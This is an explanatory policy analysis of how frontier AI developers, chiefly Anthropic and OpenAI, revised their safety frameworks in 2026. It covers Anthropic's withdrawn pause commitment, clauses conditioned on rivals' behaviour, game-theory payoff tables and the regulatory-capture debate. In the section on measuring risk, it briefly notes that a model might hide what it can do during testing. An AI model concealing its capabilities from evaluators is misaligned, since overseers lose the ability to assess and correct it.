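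Critics who want less regulation suspect Anthropic of a different motive. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". This means that an industry, or a few companies in it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a conservative account, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

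Rules can protect large companies from competition because part of the cost of complying is fixed. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on evaluators and lawyers, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earned $50 billion. The larger company might gain if the cost discouraged a competitor.

Anthropic's June framework limits this effect by exempting companies below its thresholds for revenue and research spending. The speed limit would also affect the leading companies most, since they are building much stronger models and rivals could catch up during the wait. But a company that grew past the revenue threshold would still face a system that its largest competitors had helped design and already knew how to use.

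Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, and replied that the company had tried to put prudence ahead of profit. In his November essay, he also says it has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These sacrifices are some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but a sincere company can still propose rules that happen to benefit it.

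Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei from the opposite side. He agrees that commercial competition could cause a race to the bottom and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when guided by a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. He accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think this justifies trusting him with so much power.

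Sacks's charge and the complaint that Anthropic's October bill was too weak are both consistent with a company writing rules it can easily comply with, but they suggest different remedies. Legislators can raise the thresholds or pay for the evaluations if the rules are too expensive for small companies, and can broaden the grounds for blocking a model if the rules are too easy on large ones. The November essay's proposals would do more to address the second complaint than the first.

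### Will the United States review models before release?

No federal law in force in early December 2026 requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. When Amodei published his proposals in June, he argued that an executive order by President Trump should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The chief executives of several AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei writes advocates steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators.

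Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a voluntary federal testing programme. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws specifically about developing AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because the override was too broad.

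Voluntary tests can inform or embarrass a company, but a company in a hurry can decline to take part. For a federal review to determine whether a model can be released, Congress would have to make it compulsory, fund enough testers, and decide what happens if they haven't finished by the planned release date. If developers could release the model anyway, they would have little reason to cooperate quickly, but if they had to wait indefinitely, an understaffed agency could delay safe models for months. Legislators could set a deadline and let the agency extend it once for a stated reason.

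Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any bill would still need the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

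## Why do the developers' rules differ?

The seven developers worry about much the same dangers but have written different rules for them. Five explanations seem plausible: competition, uncertainty about how to measure risk, the way models reach users, company structure, and legal exposure. Developers openly cite the first two. The other three are mostly inferences from what the companies wrote and when they wrote it.

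Competition best explains why the leading developers made some promises depend on what their rivals do, and uncertainty is the best explanation for so many rules relying on judgement. Neither explanation fits every company. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which withdrew its central promise in February 2026 and publicly explained why.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the original public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

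The promise had an exception in a footnote, and GovAI traces how it changed. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version of the policy was much broader. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to act.

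Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought everyone should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't good enough | Don't train or deploy the model | No general promise to pause |
| Existing protections against known weapons | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
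| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts from a more modest plan and does more in certain situations |
| Future work on safety | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals |

Anthropic withdrew promises about more capable models it expected to build, but did not weaken any protection already in place. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, it added that it might still pause in situations the policy didn't list.

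In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

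Anthropic had expected some of this in 2023. It hoped that by the time its models became so capable, governments would see the danger and help. When they didn't, Anthropic could have defined the higher standards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

### The collective-action argument

A collective action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each has a reason not to hold back alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the argument that the company made in February. It can be set out like this:

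1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace.
3. The developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. These losses could outweigh the risk that the pause prevents.
5. A company shouldn't bind itself in advance to something that could make the world less safe.
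6. Therefore, Anthropic shouldn't promise to meet the strictest standards alone. It should promise what it can do regardless of its rivals and recommend the rest to everyone.

Anthropic states the first three premises almost in these words. It implies the fourth when it claims that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe". The conclusion does not follow without something like the fifth.

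The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on quantities nobody knows. Suppose three careless developers each add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careful one adds half a point. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from 3.5 points to 3. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the others' combined risk by more than half a point, or a sixth. This could happen if the careful developer's customers and best researchers moved to its rivals, or if the rivals had been relying on its safety research. It might not happen, particularly if the pause was short or alarmed a government into acting.

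Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in that situation. The collective-action argument explains why a company would want such an exception, but not why Anthropic replaced the whole rule instead of using the exception when needed.

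### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of version 3.0, tried to explain the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he isn't neutral, but he is unusually frank about the old policy's faults. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and describes it mainly as correcting a bad design.

Karnofsky objects mainly to the old policy's incentives. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want its risk assessments written under that pressure.

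Later events give this argument some support. Zinner reported that in November 2026 Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for automated research. By then, doing so no longer forced it to stop. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have declared this under the old policy, and securities law gave it another reason to be candid.

Karnofsky also thinks a pause would have been a poor way to warn others. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic was in this position on the risk of its models helping someone make biological weapons. It strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out the danger, and more than nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused at such a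 moment to look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

Karnofsky does credit the old policy with improving Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. These needed work from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and he doubts they would have done it without a public goal. But the policy also required protecting the weights from state-backed thieves once models reached certain thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought might happen within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or selling the models only in very limited settings. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope the models didn't reach the thresholds that soon.

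From this he concludes that a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's new roadmap follows this principle. When Anthropic set its goal for automated red-teaming in February, it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but it finished ahead of schedule. This is encouraging, but it is only one goal, and a company that chooses its own targets may start to choose easy ones.

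### Did Anthropic break a promise?

A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post agreed with parts of it but called the change a "meaningful breaking of a promise". Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast like Odysseus, so that they couldn't give in to temptation later. The critic had also warned that Anthropic could never secure its weights against state-backed hackers and would end up changing the rule, but employees dismissed the warning.

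Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. But the policy always allowed for revision, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits instead of treating any retreat as dishonourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the original commitments, and discusses whether Anthropic broke promises and whether it had benefited from people relying on them.

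Even a change that is right on its merits can wrong some of those people. Someone who joined Anthropic, or defended it to legislators, because they expected it to pause can't take that help back. And if a company will drop any promise once it decides the merits favour that, outsiders can learn little more from the promise than what the company intends today. Karnofsky's best answer is that changing the policy took a year of hard work, so the policy did constrain Anthropic to some extent.

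He also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against this because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and because dropping a commitment just when it became inconvenient would have set a worse example for rivals. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic let the misunderstanding last for more than two years.

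### GovAI's assessment

The two researchers who assessed version 3.0 for GovAI, giving their own views rather than the organisation's, disliked it at first. They then compared three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and become more open about its risks. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

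The researchers still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation more than publishing a Risk Report that admits the danger and justifies going ahead. A pause would also have been a more credible warning. They suggested promises that Anthropic could have added with little burden, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. They worried that other companies would weaken their promises too, without publishing Risk Reports.

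Their sharpest criticism was that a company with a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since pushed harder for it. On 4 June 2026, it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It then proposed legislation, though critics thought the October draft was much too weak.

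### What the clauses on competitors require

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies both take account of rivals, but they push in opposite directions.

| Developer | Situation | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own requirements, under certain conditions |
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival soon will | It requires a strong safety argument and delays as needed, for as long as it has a significant lead |
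| Anthropic | Strong evidence shows that all rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | It matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, and delays as needed |
| Anthropic | Strong evidence shows that a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay |
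| Google DeepMind | None specified | It has no specific duty |

Google DeepMind says some measures work fully only if developers adopt them widely. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it added that its own adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't specify which companies, or how many, would have to do so, so an outsider couldn't tell when the condition was met.

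### When a clause prevents a race

Whether such a clause makes the industry safer depends on what the rival wants and what each company can see. Suppose two developers, A and B, choose between strong and weak safeguards every month. The first number in each cell is A's monthly gain, and the second is B's.

| | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
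| A has weak safeguards | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With weak safeguards, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B's safeguards are strong, and 1 instead of 0 if B's are weak. The same is true for B, so both choose weak safeguards and get 1, although each would get 3 if both chose strong ones. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline.

Now suppose each company announces that it will keep strong safeguards unless the other weakens its safeguards, in which case it will weaken its own too. If B weakens its safeguards, it earns 4 a month until A notices and 1 a month after that. Over ten months, B would earn 30 by keeping strong safeguards. By weakening them, it would earn 28 if A took six months to notice, but 31 if A took seven. The clause therefore prevents a race if the companies can check on each other fairly quickly, but not otherwise. It can also start a race by accident if A wrongly concludes that B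 has cheated and lowers its own safeguards, which gives B a reason to do the same.

Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry in 2026. In his view, some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If B is one of these, the numbers might look like this:

| | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
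| A has weak safeguards | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

B now gets more when both companies have weak safeguards (2) than when both have strong ones (1), because B would stay in second place if both had strong ones. A's threat to match B therefore no longer deters B. B weakens its safeguards and the clause lets A do the same, which raises A's gain from 1 to 2. But there are now two poorly protected models instead of one, and the public, whose losses aren't in the table, is worse off.

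OpenAI's conditions for itself reduce this danger. Having to confirm that the risk has changed makes an accidental race less likely. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival still lets the least careful company with a comparable model set the minimum. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and that company's scored 30, OpenAI could lower its own from 80 to 31, as long as it concluded that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

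Anthropic's clauses can't start a race to weaker safeguards, because they only specify when the company should do more. But they may not stop a race already under way. If two developers have weak safeguards, and each will strengthen its own only after seeing the other do so, neither will move first. Anthropic's duty to match its rivals also depends on strong evidence about all of them. Even if four rivals were all careful and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting it about all four.

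Karnofsky acknowledges this weakness. He describes the clauses as signals of Anthropic's intentions, since a company seldom knows how well its rivals protect their models or even how capable their unreleased models are. He opposed a stricter rule that would make Anthropic pause unless it had evidence that rivals were being careful, because that rule could force a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. If the other leading companies published better evidence about their safeguards, clauses like Anthropic's would have more effect.

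### How far competition explains the rules

If competition shapes the rules, the companies with the strongest models and the closest rivals should be the ones that make exceptions for competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit this pattern. OpenAI also cites competition as a reason for common rules, arguing that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough" without shared standards on when to slow down or stop.

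But the same competitive pressure led OpenAI to reserve the right to do less and Anthropic to list situations in which it must do more. Competition can explain why both companies mention their rivals, but not why their clauses differ so much.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also fits this explanation poorly. When it suspected in August that Astra might have reached its Critical level, it paused part of its work and added security requirements without waiting for its rivals to do the same. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would pause alone for long because of this kind of policy. OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks, so they don't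 refute his prediction, but they show that a company facing close competition will sometimes accept a delay.

### Uncertainty about how to measure risk

Developers often say that they can't write exact rules because the science isn't ready. Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, so it can't argue strongly that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. OpenAI similarly says that rigorous safety cases are hard to write because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability.

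If measurement is the main problem, we would expect companies to write precise rules for dangers they can test well and general ones for the rest. OpenAI's framework roughly follows this pattern. It has a detailed threshold for hacking, where testers can check whether an attack works, and none for misalignment, where a model might hide what it can do.

Ease of measurement explains Anthropic's thresholds less well. The company has no threshold for cyberattacks, although they are among the easier dangers to test. Its threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress, which is precise but hard to measure. METR's estimates of the acceleration still ranged widely after eleven weeks inside the company.

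xAI is an even clearer exception. It works with the same imperfect tests as everyone else but has set percentage limits for its models. A company that can't measure a risk directly can choose a number that it can measure, or it can rely on its staff's judgement. The science doesn't determine which.

Rules that rely on judgement also suit a company that wants to stay free to decide later, so it is hard to tell whether a company chose them out of real uncertainty or for convenience. One test is whether its rules become more exact as its tests of models improve. Anthropic hopes that its recommendations for the industry will become "increasingly specific over time", and readers can check later versions to see whether they do.

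### How models reach users

The way companies sell their models may have shaped their safety frameworks, but this explanation is mostly inference because companies rarely say so. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls it would have on its own service, so it has to judge the model's safety before release. If another company's cloud platform serves the model, the two companies have to agree on who operates the safeguards.

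One would therefore expect developers of hosted models to rely on classifiers and monitoring, and developers of open models to focus on a model's capabilities before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on controls they can adjust after release. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models when it wrote its 2025 framework, and the company keeps a model internal if the remaining risk is high.

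Cloud distribution is less visible in the published rules, but Karnofsky describes some of the work it requires. Anthropic had to get the partners that serve its models on other platforms to follow the same basic rules and run the same classifiers. If a partner didn't, an attacker could use the model on that partner's platform instead of Anthropic's own service. A framework that describes only the developer's own controls may therefore leave out part of the system that customers use.

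OpenAI and Google don't fit the pattern neatly, because each sells access to its most capable models while publishing the weights of other models. Each uses a single framework for both kinds of release. Microsoft and Amazon have different rules even though both run large cloud platforms. They divide risk into levels differently and give deployment decisions to different kinds of executive.

### Company structure

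Companies' rules on who takes part in safety decisions roughly fit their governance structures, at least on paper. Anthropic, which says its governance commitments are meant to promote "internal and external accountability", has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. One would expect companies with such bodies to involve them in safety decisions, and older, larger companies to use the executives and auditors they already have. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's board committee both have a role, while Microsoft and Amazon rely on senior executives.

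The February rewrite is hard to explain this way. Anthropic had the Trust before and after the rewrite, but it dropped the promise to pause and only had to consult the trustees. OpenAI gave its chief executive the final decision on releases even though a nonprofit controls the company.

Dependence on AI revenue doesn't predict the rules well either. Anthropic came first when SaferAI scored twelve frameworks in 2025. If financial pressure were the main cause of weak rules, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta should have the strictest ones, because they earn most of their money outside AI and could survive a delayed model more easily than Anthropic could.

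The employees at a company may matter more than its legal form. Karnofsky thinks policies like Anthropic's get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously, and he doubts that any wording could improve a company where nobody cares about safety. This could explain why Anthropic writes more detailed rules than richer companies do. But outsiders can't easily test this explanation, and a company can lose such employees much faster than it can change its legal structure.

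### Legal exposure

Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to focus on the most important measures, so it covers legal requirements in separate documents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it weakened a promise because it feared being sued. But if companies were trying to limit their liability, they would probably keep enforceable documents narrow, put ambitious promises elsewhere, and remove some of those promises when new laws took effect.

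Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Both companies have separate compliance documents, and less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

Karnofsky's account makes the timing look less suspicious, because he says he started pushing for the change in February 2025, months before California passed the law. A company that mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits would also have published less. The new policy requires regular Risk Reports, which increased Anthropic's legal exposure in one respect, because California could seek penalties for any materially misleading statement in them about catastrophic risk.

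The prospect of regulation may also influence companies' rules. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than something nobody has tried. Anthropic likewise believes that voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped shape the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt strict practices early if they want strict laws, and to promise as little as possible if they oppose them.
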